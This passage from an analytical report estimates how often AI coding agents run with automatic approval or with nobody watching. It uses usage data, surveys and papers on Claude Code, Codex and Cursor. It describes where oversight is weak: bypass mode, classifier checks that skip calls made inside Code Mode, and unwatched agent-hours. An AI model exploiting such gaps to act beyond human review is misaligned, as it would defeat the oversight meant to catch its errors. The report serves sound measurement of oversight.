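| Equally long | 25% |
| Twice as long | 40% |
| Three times as long | 50% |
| Five times as long | 63% |

To allow for switching, let *a* be the fraction of running time that sessions starting in bypass mode spend in that mode, and *b* the fraction that other sessions spend in it. The share becomes (*sra* + (1 − *s*)*b*) ÷ (*sr* + 1 − *s*). If bypass sessions run twice as long, *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, the share is 42%. In this example, switching into and out of bypass mode nearly cancels out, so the share differs from *s* mainly because bypass sessions run longer.

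The value of *r* is probably above 1, because people turn off prompts partly so they can leave the agent alone with a long task. But it might not be if people use bypass mode mainly for quick jobs in a throwaway container and keep Manual mode for long days in the company's main codebase. The 25% covers only interactive sessions, not scripted runs.

### Human involvement on the public API

The API study is the broadest published measurement because it covers agents built by thousands of customers. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. The rest are spread across business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and other fields, none of which makes up more than a few per cent.

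Claude labelled 73% of the calls that Anthropic sampled as having a human in the loop in some way. This is a much looser condition than approval, because a person who gives the agent an instruction and reads the answer an hour later could count without approving a single action. The 73% therefore isn't directly comparable to the 25% from Claude Code, which measures different behaviour.

Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who auto-approve more often in Claude Code. It couldn't test the second explanation on the API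 because it has no measure of users' experience there.

Anthropic treats these shares as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. A simple correction shows how much this could matter. Let *O* be the share of calls labelled as having no human, and let *c* be the fraction of the calls without a human that the labeller finds. If a "no human" label is always right, then

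true share without a human = *O* ÷ *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 80%. The 27% then becomes about 34%. In a sample of 1,000 calls, 338 would have no human, and the labeller would find 270 of them and mislabel the other 68.

| Calls without a human that the labeller finds (assumed) | True share without a human |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 80% | 34% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 50% | 54% |

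If the labeller finds 80% of the calls without a human, the same correction raises their share from 13% to 16% for minimal-complexity tasks and from 33% to 41% for high-complexity ones. But the labeller may miss more of these calls on complex tasks. Long, complicated jobs contain more text, so they are more likely to include text from a person who isn't steering the agent, such as the writer of an email that the agent is sorting. If the labeller found 90% of the calls without a human on simple tasks and 70% on complex ones, the corrected shares would be 14% and 47%, a difference of 33 percentage points instead of the uncorrected 20.

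The estimate can also undercount human involvement. Anthropic sees only what passes through its API, so an agent that appears to work alone may have a person checking its output before anything happens. For example, a customer-service agent might write replies overnight that an employee reads and sends in the morning. Claude would be right that no human appears in the context, even though an employee reviews the replies. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the involvement that Claude could see, and hidden review could make total involvement higher than what was visible.

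The large sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty from labelling errors. Treating the 998,481 calls as independent would give a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point, but a modest change in the assumed labelling error rate moves the estimate by seven points. Hand-labelling a few hundred calls from each level of complexity would reduce the uncertainty more than machine-labelling another million.

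Some tool calls made without human involvement still have safeguards. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Since 27% of calls had no apparent human involvement and only 20% had no apparent safeguard, at least 7% had an apparent safeguard but no apparent human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

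The study also gives some idea of what agents do on their own outside programming. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, with high scores for agents that appear to operate independently of explicit instructions. Automated checks that a system is running (8.0), cryptocurrency trades (7.7), meeting reminders (7.6) and monitoring email for urgent messages (7.5) were among the groups of similar calls with the highest averages. The scores don't measure whether a person was present, though it seems unlikely that anyone approves these tasks step by step. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test.

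### The default change of August 14, 2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The headline of its announcement also includes the Ultra plan. From that date, the share of sessions with automatic approval could rise sharply even if users' preferences stayed the same.

Auto mode had been spreading for months before that. Anthropic launched it on March 24 as a preview for the Team plan. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) reports that it reached the Pro plan that week. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) announced it for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, but they had to opt in. Anthropic made auto mode generally available on July 10. By July 11, these cloud customers no longer had to opt in, according to *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026), a summary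 by the Japanese IT company Classmethod. So the June 2026 figures come from a period when many users could already choose auto mode but few had it by default.

The 25% counts only bypass mode. Comparing it with a later total for all automatic approval will show a very large increase, partly because other kinds of automatic approval were already in use in June but weren't counted.

The change also didn't reach everyone on the same day. Anyone who hadn't updated Claude Code still started in Manual mode. Users who had saved a different default kept it, though Claude Code shows many of them a one-time prompt to switch. The change didn't affect people who launch each session with the bypass flag, because the flag overrides the default. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.251, from late August, fixed a bug that started the first session on a fresh installation in Manual mode for accounts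 that should have started in auto mode. New users in the first two weeks therefore look more cautious in the data than they were.

Auto mode has since become the default for Enterprise and cloud-platform customers too, at least in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In August, it was still opt-in for Enterprise customers, developers who pay through the API, and those who use Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic planned to make it the default for them within about a month. Anthropic says the change came with version 2.1.283, which was released between mid-September and early November 2026, judging by the company's dated release notes.

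Many of these customers may still start in Manual mode because of administrators' settings, the health-privacy configuration or their choice of model. On the cloud platforms, auto mode works only with fairly recent models, and a session with an older one starts in Manual mode. A company that has standardised on Sonnet 4.5, for example, won't see the change until it upgrades its model.

The other Claude apps are on a separate schedule. On October 22, Anthropic updated its August post to say that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans during the following week. It would email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for their organisations. Data combined from several apps will therefore have at least three breaks: one in mid-August, one when Enterprise and cloud customers installed the newer version, and one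 around the end of October.

Because of the staggered schedule, Team customers started in auto mode by default for several weeks after August 14 while Enterprise customers didn't. An analyst with data on both groups could estimate the new default's effect by comparing how their shares of automatic approval changed, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If automatic approval rose by 50 points among Team customers and by 10 among Enterprise customers, the new default would account for about 40 points of the Team rise, and the other 10 would have happened anyway.

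The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which is questionable because companies could adopt auto mode early. Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, made it the default for all 550 employees through a central setting. One such decision changes the default for hundreds of users at once, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole organisations rather than individual users.

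### Reporting three shares instead of one

After the default change, a single figure for automatic approval combines bypass sessions, which almost nothing checks, with sessions that a classifier checks. The two shares may also move in opposite directions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, who wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risk and chose auto mode. If enough people do the same, the total share of sessions with automatic approval will rise while the bypass share falls.

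It would be better to publish separate shares for bypass, classifier-checked and person-approved sessions. In the example below, the 25% is the published figure and every other number is invented.

| Sessions by starting mode | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 25% | 15% |
| Classifier-checked | 10% | 65% |
| Person-approved | 65% | 20% |
| All automatic approval | 35% | 80% |

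Most of the change was a shift from sessions approved by a person to sessions checked by a classifier, which is visible only when all three shares are reported. A reader who saw only the bottom row, where automatic approval more than doubled, might conclude that agents had become much less supervised. But sessions with almost no checks, shown in the top row, fell by two fifths. The effect on safety depends on how well people and classifiers catch bad actions.

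Reports should also give the same three categories in agent-hours, splitting sessions wherever the mode changes. Anthropic could produce such a table from data it already handles, since it analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people for a study covering October 2025 to April 2026.

Some sessions don't fit their label, most often those in the person-approved category, such as manual sessions with broad allow rules. A company can also connect its own reviewer. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. In a count by mode, those sessions could have appeared under Manual, although they worked much like auto mode.

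Two recent options also let a Manual session run from start to finish without prompting anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic added `--permission-prompts none` for unattended machines, which refuses every call that would otherwise bring up a prompt. In November it added a similar setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that also works in ordinary terminal sessions. A session should therefore count as person-approved only if Claude Code could prompt a person and most of the prompts were not settled in advance by a broad rule. Scripted runs should be reported separately.

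The classifier-checked category has exceptions too. In a feature called Code Mode, the classifier reviews the agent's code once before it runs but doesn't review the tool calls that the code makes, so one check can cover dozens of calls. Published figures on how often the classifier intervenes would help. According to Gusto's own analysis, about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal. But Gusto is a single company that Anthropic chose to feature, so its rate can't be generalized to all users.

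In the interviews, people also seem to choose the mode to suit the task. The same Gusto engineer turns off auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches to manual review when Claude Code comments on a colleague's work. If this is common, automatic approval covers a smaller share of the most dangerous actions than of all sessions. In the API study, human involvement was lowest on the most complex tasks, which suggests the opposite, but complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous. Deleting a production database takes one step, and writing a compiler takes thousands but rarely endangers anything.

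### Other products and public settings files

All the figures so far come from Anthropic and cover only its own products and models, not Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot or Google's Gemini tools. Anthropic warns that agents built on other providers' models may show different patterns of adoption.

The 25% would not apply to another product even if its users had the same habits. In Codex, for example, a session without prompts may still have a sandbox, so a comparable figure would need separate shares for sessions with the sandbox, sessions without it, and sessions where the reviewing agent handles the requests. For Cursor, the closest equivalent is the share of sessions in Run Everything. For non-coding agents, the closest published figure is the API study's 73%, which combines programming with all other uses.

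Inventories of product features don't show what share of sessions run with automatic approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents, assigns Claude Code a range of autonomy levels, from plan mode, where it is most like a simple chatbot, to automatic approval, where it can take many steps by itself. This range shows what users can do, but nearly all of them could be at one end of it. Entries also go out of date quickly. The index describes Claude Code as read-only by default, with explicit approval for edits and commands, but within months this was no longer true of most new interactive sessions.

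Settings files in public code repositories could be an independent source of data, since anyone can read them without a vendor's help. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) discusses how to study agents through the traces they leave in repositories. It also describes the permissions for each tool, which can be always allowed, allowed case by case with a person's approval, or forbidden. A researcher could collect Claude Code settings files from a large sample of repositories and count how many contain a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`.

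A researcher who counted settings files in public repositories would get a share of repositories, and could infer very little from it about the use of bypass mode or auto mode. Claude Code ignores both modes when a project's own settings file names them as the starting mode. Anthropic documents that a project file that sets bypass mode produces a session in Manual mode, so a naive count of such files would mistake Manual sessions for bypass sessions. Users can turn these modes on through settings in their home folder or the command that starts the session, and neither is normally part of a public repository. Classmethod noted in July 2026 that Claude Code also stopped reading the detailed configuration of auto mode from a local settings file inside the repository, so users have to keep it in their home folder.

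Project files are better evidence of shared allow rules and of projects that start everyone in plan mode or with automatic acceptance of edits, because those settings do take effect. Researchers can also search a repository's scripts and automated workflows, since a scripted run that uses the bypass flag usually has the flag written out in the command. This search would show how many projects have such a script, but not how often or how recently it runs.

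## How many hours do agents work with nobody watching?

Usage data can show how long agents run but rarely whether anyone is watching, so the best evidence on unattended hours is indirect. Among the heaviest users of Codex inside OpenAI, agents run for about 71 hours per person per day. If each person watched one agent at a time, at least 77% of those hours would be unwatched. For typical users, whose agents mostly work for less than a minute at a time, the published data are consistent with almost any unwatched share.

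### How long a turn lasts

Anthropic timed turns in all interactive use of Claude Code. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

It then fell to about 42 minutes in February. Anthropic suggests that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in more varied work, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads the end of the chart as a rebound after the release of Opus 4.6, though Anthropic's text mentions only the decline.

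The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool with bigger jobs. But turn length is an imperfect measure of how much an agent does alone. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that divides the work among subagents.

SWE-chat, the public collection of session logs introduced earlier, allows a comparison with data from outside the company. Baumann and colleagues collect the logs from public GitHub repositories that use a logging tool from the company Entire. The second version, from September 2026, covers 707 repositories and 589 users. The researchers measured turn lengths only in the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data.

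| | Anthropic's data | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the sample | All interactive Claude Code users | Open-source developers who chose to publish their logs |
| Period | Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at the January peak | 55 minutes |

The two samples differ too much for the last row to be read as growth from 45 to 55 minutes. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection also misses sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, because logs become public only along with saved work. Some of those sessions may be long runs that went wrong while the developer was away. In both samples, though, most turns last well under two minutes and a very few last close to an hour.

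Users in SWE-chat interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote, and it changed little during the year. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Unlike an interruption, pushback came after the turn had ended, so it shows only that users looked at the result.

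### Why a short median says little about total hours

Total running time equals the number of turns multiplied by the mean length of a turn. A few very long turns can make the mean many times larger than the median, so using the median instead would underestimate the total. The 1,000 turns below are invented, with lengths distributed roughly as in the two samples.

| Number of turns | Length of each | Total minutes | Minutes after the first five |
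|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30 seconds | 450 | 0 |
| 90 | 3 minutes | 270 | 0 |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 180 | 135 |
| 1 | 55 minutes | 55 | 50 |
| **1,000** | | **955** | **185** |

The median turn lasts 30 seconds, but the ten longest turns account for a quarter of the running time. If the user watches the first five minutes of every turn and then leaves, the agent runs unattended for 185 of 955 minutes, or 19% of the time. If she also starts an eight-hour background run overnight and leaves it after five minutes, the unattended share rises to 46%, while the median turn still lasts 30 seconds.

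Neither sample would likely include that overnight run if a script had started it, because Anthropic's figures cover only interactive sessions and Baumann and colleagues filtered out apparent bots.

The interruption rate has the same weakness as the median. At 4.5%, the user would interrupt 45 of the 1,000 turns. She could interrupt none of the ten longest turns and the rate would hardly change, so a rate per turn shows very little about supervision during the long turns, which matter most. A rate for turns longer than ten minutes would be much more useful.

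SWE-chat reports some mean turn lengths, but they are hard to reconcile with its percentiles. Turns lasted 6.3 minutes on average when they began with a request to write code, and 3.5 minutes when they began with a request to explain or test it. If nine in ten turns last less than 1.5 minutes, as they do in the Claude Code sessions, an overall mean of 3.5 minutes would require the remaining tenth to average more than 21 minutes. That seems too long for a sample whose 99.9th percentile is 55 minutes. The means may also include the other agents in the collection, or a few extremely long turns may be raising them.

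Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool. A user would need 1,600 turns of 45 seconds to fill that time without pauses, so the median turn length is a poor guide to total use. Users presumably spend some of the 20 hours reading and typing, so the figure isn't a count of agent-hours, and a few very heavy users could be raising the average.

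### Agent-hours per person in Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct published data on agent-hours per person. It compares three groups of Codex users: individuals on personal plans, people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. All six authors are affiliated with OpenAI, and three also hold university posts.

On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent turns a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock and nearly 88% more than in early April. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports a little more cautiously that users at this level regularly exceeded 60 hours a day across several agents working in parallel.

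Outside OpenAI, daily runtime was substantially lower, and the typical user ran Codex only now and then during the day. The paper charts these hours, but its text gives only growth rates for the top of the range. Runtime at the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% among organisational users and about 50% among individuals.

The groups also differ in how many agents they run at once. In the week before June 11, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users never had two agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. These figures describe each user's busiest moment of the week. Two turns counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for 30 seconds, so a user who had one such overlap is in the same category as one who runs two agents all day.

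OpenAI staff have no limits on how much AI they use, and the company trains them to use it. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI isn't representative of a typical organisation. Runtime also varied widely within the company, with the 99th percentile at 28 times the median. Applying the 71 hours to Codex users in general would therefore greatly overstate their unattended time.

The researchers measured runtime by adding up the time Codex took to respond and any gap of up to 30 minutes between responses, because a tool may be running during the gap. A 20-minute wait for an approval could therefore count as 20 minutes of work, which would overstate the total. The researchers also left out turns run by batch scripts, which lowers it. Not all the runtime involves actions on the user's computer or accounts. In the week before June 11, about 60% of Codex turns used an external tool, and the rest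 produced only text.

The study also estimates how long tasks would take a person, which is easy to mistake for how long the agent ran. In May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours, up from 2.1% in December. A language model estimated those hours from the text of the request. If Codex finishes such a task in forty minutes, it adds forty minutes to total agent-hours.

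### How much can one person watch?

Even when nobody records who is watching, a person's limited attention puts a floor under the unattended share. Let *H* be the number of agent-hours that one person's agents run in a day, *W* the number of hours that the person spends watching, and *k* the number of agents she can watch at once. She can cover at most *kW* agent-hours, so

unwatched share of agent-hours ≥ 1 − *kW* ÷ *H*

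When the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero. For OpenAI staff at the 99th percentile, *H* is 71. If someone is awake for 16 hours and spends all of that time watching one agent at a time, 55 of the 71 hours go unwatched, or 77%. With the more cautious figure of 60 agent-hours, the floor is 73%.

Nobody watches agents for 16 hours a day, but people can watch more than one at once. The table shows the floor for other values.

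| Agents watched at once | Watching for 16 hours | Watching for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 89% |
| 2 | 55% | 77% |
| 3 | 32% | 66% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% |

The answer depends heavily on how many agents one person can watch, which is hard to determine. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 developers with long experience of running agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Ten arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, which suggests that it is too strict to assume a person can watch only one agent at a time.

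But glancing at a session provides only weak oversight. The same developers often missed updates when they turned away, even briefly. They were especially likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, and some returned to find that an agent had been stuck for a while. Long and colleagues also cite measurements showing that coding agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about 5. At those rates, a person can't read everything even one agent writes as it writes it.

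The researchers then built a dashboard to make supervision easier and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, participants supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment and completed more work. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard may have helped people follow more agents without helping them stop more of them in time.

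The hours agents run while their user sleeps give another lower bound on unattended work, one that doesn't depend on how many agents a person can watch at once. If the 71 hours were spread evenly over the day, a third of them would fall during eight hours of sleep. Daily totals don't show how the hours were spread. Someone who ran agents only during her 16 waking hours would need to average between four and five at once to reach 71 hours, which is plausible for this group.

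The 77% floor also depends on the accuracy of the runtime figure. If a fifth of the 71 hours were waiting time, agents would have worked for 57 hours and the floor would be 72%. The researchers assign an entire turn to the day it began, so some of a long turn may have run the next day, when its user had another 16 hours to watch. A colleague could also have been watching some of the agents. None of these corrections seems likely to bring the floor close to zero, but if users also watched two agents at once, the combined effect could bring it below half.

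The median OpenAI employee, with 2.5 agent-hours a day, could have watched all of that work or none of it, so the minimum number of unattended agent-hours is zero.

A later figure covers a whole organisation rather than the top 1%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. If every researcher spent all day watching one agent at a time, at least 68% of the agent-hours (1 − 1 ÷ 3.1) would still go unwatched. That minimum would fall to 35% if each researcher could watch two agents at once, and to almost zero with three.

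The minimum share of agent hours that nobody watches is higher when use is uneven, because people with time to spare don't watch other people's agents. Suppose two researchers' agents run for a total of 49.6 hours, which matches the average of 3.1 eight-hour workdays each. If the hours are split equally, the minimum is 68%. If one researcher's agents run for 4 hours and the other's for 45.6, the first has only 4 hours of work to watch, and the minimum rises to 76%. OpenAI adds that its data cover most, but not all, coding-agent use, so the true average may be above 3.1 workdays.

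Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. That is evidence of some supervision, but one intervention shows only that someone was present at that point in the task.

### Cloud agents and other background runs

The studies of turn length and runtime largely leave out background runs. For these runs, companies and outside trackers mostly publish counts of output, usually pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project's code, which other people can review first.

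Cursor reports that agents working on their own in the cloud create more than 30% of the pull requests merged into the company's own code. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, has counted 614,000 pull requests opened by Cursor's background agents. Amplifying (2026) attributed 225.8 million pieces of public output to 22 agents as of November 30, 2026. This total combines different units because the index counts signed commits (saved sets of changes) for some agents but cloud pull requests for Codex, which doesn't sign its commits.

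These counts show that background agents do a lot of work, but they can't be converted into hours without much more information. One reason is that many runs don't lead to a pull request. Cursor's *Insights Lab* found that in June 2026, about a third of single-turn cloud-agent conversations opened one, compared with more than four in five of those with at least twelve turns. Of the pull requests from single-turn conversations, 67% were eventually merged, which works out to one merged pull request for every four or five such conversations.

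Running times vary even more. One agent may fix a typo in two minutes while another spends all night moving a project to a new database, and each opens one pull request. If runs averaged ten minutes and four in five opened a pull request, the 614,000 pull requests would represent about 130,000 agent-hours. If runs averaged two hours and only a third opened one, the total would be 3.7 million, nearly thirty times as much.

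An agent's name on a piece of work doesn't mean that it worked alone, either. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* found signs of an agent in 21% of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests, and Claude Code alone accounted for 19.4%. Developers often use Claude Code interactively, so they may have watched it make every change. Counting agents' names can also miss unattended work. When someone uses the agent inside Cursor's editor, the pull request appears under the developer's own name, even if the agent worked unattended for an hour.

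In a sample of 268 merged pull requests by agents, Amplifying found that 44% had a human reviewer. Someone who reviews the finished work can keep bad code out of the project, but can't undo a message the agent sent or recover data it leaked while running.

Token use is a somewhat better guide to hours than pull requests, because an agent uses tokens for as long as the model is working, even if the work never leads to a pull request. But it is a poor guide when the agent spends most of its time waiting for slow tests. The top 10% of Cursor users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens. If hours are similarly concentrated, a sample that misses the heaviest users will miss most of the hours.

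Scheduled jobs and always-on personal agents are even harder to count from the outside. A nightly job that checks a project for 20 minutes adds ten agent-hours a month, but it may never open a pull request if it finds no problems. With personal agents, the risk is overcounting. An assistant that checks its owner's email every five minutes, taking ten seconds each time, is on all day but works for only 48 minutes. Multiplying the number of such assistants by 24 hours would overstate their daily agent-hours by a factor of thirty.

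A company that hosts these runs could measure the unattended hours fairly well. It knows when each run starts and stops, what started it, and usually when a user has the run open on screen. If a cloud agent works for two hours and its owner has the run open for ten minutes, at least 110 of the 120 minutes, or about 92%, are unattended.

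## What can surveys of users add?

In a survey, users can report whether anyone was watching the agent, why they chose a permission mode, and how much work they gave to other companies' agents. Logs from a single product don't reliably record any of this. In one 2026 survey, about 40% of software practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Such answers can't be converted into a share of hours, because the questions in this survey and the others below are about habits or code.

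Developers very often use more than one coding agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 91% used at least two and 74% at least three. If a developer answers every prompt in Claude Code but leaves Codex running overnight, Anthropic's data would show only the careful use and OpenAI's only the careless use.

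### How practitioners describe their supervision

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the findings to write a questionnaire, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight of them had not noticed agents asking for permission, so the researchers didn't ask them about permissions and oversight. The other 107 described their oversight as follows.

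| Approach to oversight | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before the agent starts | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

Respondents could choose several answers and chose 2.7 on average. At least ten people both interrupt agents while they are working and let them run with little monitoring, presumably on different occasions. The 40.2% therefore includes people who supervise most of their agents' work closely.

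When a permission request appears, 47.7% of respondents said they read it carefully, 33.6% said they skim it, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Yet elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. At least 24 people claimed to pay close attention but did not claim to read requests carefully, so an analyst could report either 48% or 70% of respondents as "careful", depending on which question she used.

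The interviews also give people's reasons, which logs don record. One person lets the agent write unit tests unmonitored because it stays inside a working directory. Another says that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third, who has three hours to deliver, reads nothing and tests the result at the end. A log could show the same permission mode for all three, but the first person is taking much less risk. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. If they also leave agents alone more often in such environments, unattended hours are safer on average than attended hours would be without supervision.

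The sample wasn't random. Salerno and colleagues recruited through industry contacts, social media, Reddit and the interviewees' own networks, and 53% of respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Even with a random sample of 107, the 40.2% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because people with strong views on permissions may have been keener to answer. The eight people who skipped the questions might include some who never see a request because they have turned prompts off. The figure for the full sample would be 44% if all eight let agents run with little monitoring, and 37% if none did.

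In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about the past month. In that survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The survey also asked how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services, but 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type. An "at least one" figure can only grow as the list gets longer, so it is a poor summary of how much people supervise agents.

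The researchers didn't ask about allow rules. Someone whose rule covers every Python command never sees a prompt for one, so she could truthfully answer that she rarely approves such commands without reading them.

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers give agents in 11 activities. About half gave high autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 34% for planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The other 70% may come from individual developers giving agents more autonomy in some activities than others, or from error in the answers. A survey therefore needs many people, and asking each for a "usual" level of autonomy would lose a lot of detail. Developers who gave more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards.

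### The wording of larger surveys

Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 people in April 2026. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports the headline result that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The question, about current workflows, was "do you currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention?" Each answer came with a description, shortened here.

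| Answer | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36% | I review everything before the agent changes or opens a file |
| Rarely | 24% | I review most of the work and stop the agent often |
| Sometimes | 19% | Agents work alone on simple tasks, but I often halt complex ones |
| Often | 15% | Agents work alone on all kinds of task, but I monitor them closely |
| Mostly | 6% | Agents work for long periods without my intervention |

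The first two rows add up to 60%, slightly less than the headline, but the descriptions of the answers matter more than this discrepancy. Hardly anyone using Claude Code could truthfully choose "Never", because even Manual mode lets the agent read project files without asking. Many of the 36% who chose it probably responded to the word and ignored the description. "Often" combines autonomy with close monitoring, so a developer who leaves the room has to choose "Mostly", even if she does this only for simple tasks. The 6% is the closest figure to a measure of unattended work, but it counts people rather than hours.

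Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026) invited readers of the company's blog to take the survey, so respondents selected themselves. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors are more likely to see Stack Overflow's annual survey. It also warns that the survey's main question on AI changed in 2026, which makes it difficult to compare years. Until 2025 the survey asked about AI tools in the development process. It now asks about "AI tools or AI agents" at work and has respondents tick the kinds they use.

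DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asked how often people had used several kinds of AI in the last three months. DORA's *Survey Questions* defines agent mode as "AI autonomously operating in the background, possibly making changes without direct oversight". Because the definition includes "possibly", someone who watched every change could give the same answer as someone who watched none.

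JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used a better question format in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), asking people to divide up a total from a definite period. It asked over 15,000 professional developers what percentage of last month's code at work was "fully generated by AI agents", written with some AI help, or written without any. But the amount of code, like a count of pull requests, doesn't show how long the agent worked or whether anyone watched.

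A larger sample wouldn't correct for who chooses to respond. JetBrains' previous survey covered 24,534 developers. The company's *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) says it balanced the responses by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products, but acknowledges that JetBrains users may still have been more likely to respond. Weighting can correct for country because the number of developers in each country is roughly known, but it can't correct for leaving agents unwatched because nobody knows how many developers do that.

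Surveys by security vendors are even weaker evidence. An alarming result helps the vendor sell its product, and a security manager answering on behalf of a whole company has rarely seen how its programmers work. A figure from such a survey is worth using only if the vendor publishes the question, the sample and the full set of answers.

### From habits to hours

Someone who left an agent unmonitored for five minutes and someone who did so all month would both answer yes to "do you ever let an agent run unmonitored?" Suppose the 43 people who make up Salerno and colleagues' 40.2% run agents for as many hours as everyone else and leave them unmonitored for one hour in fifty. The unmonitored share of agent-hours is then 0.8%. If those 43 people instead run agents for ten times as many hours as the others and leave them unmonitored for 90% of that time, the share is 78%. The survey answers would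 be the same in both cases. Asking "how often" helps only a little, because a person might leave agents unmonitored for half of her tasks but only a tenth of their running hours, and could base her answer on either.

People also misjudge their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which reviewers read code differently from how they meant to. In their own study, almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding of what their agents do, while 73% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but it is easier to claim full understanding on a form than to defend that claim in an interview.

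For unattended work, most of these errors probably lower the estimate. People forget scheduled jobs, and few like to admit that they weren't paying attention. Sampling may raise it, because enthusiasts are more likely to answer.

Some survey responses don't come from developers, and an open link with a reward is a bad way to recruit for a survey about automation. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded 251 because the respondent finished a 20-to-30-minute questionnaire in under 13 minutes, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. All 251 fast responses came through social media posts and referrals, where valid respondents could claim a $6 gift card, and none came through Prolific, a paid survey panel.

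### Three questions about the last session

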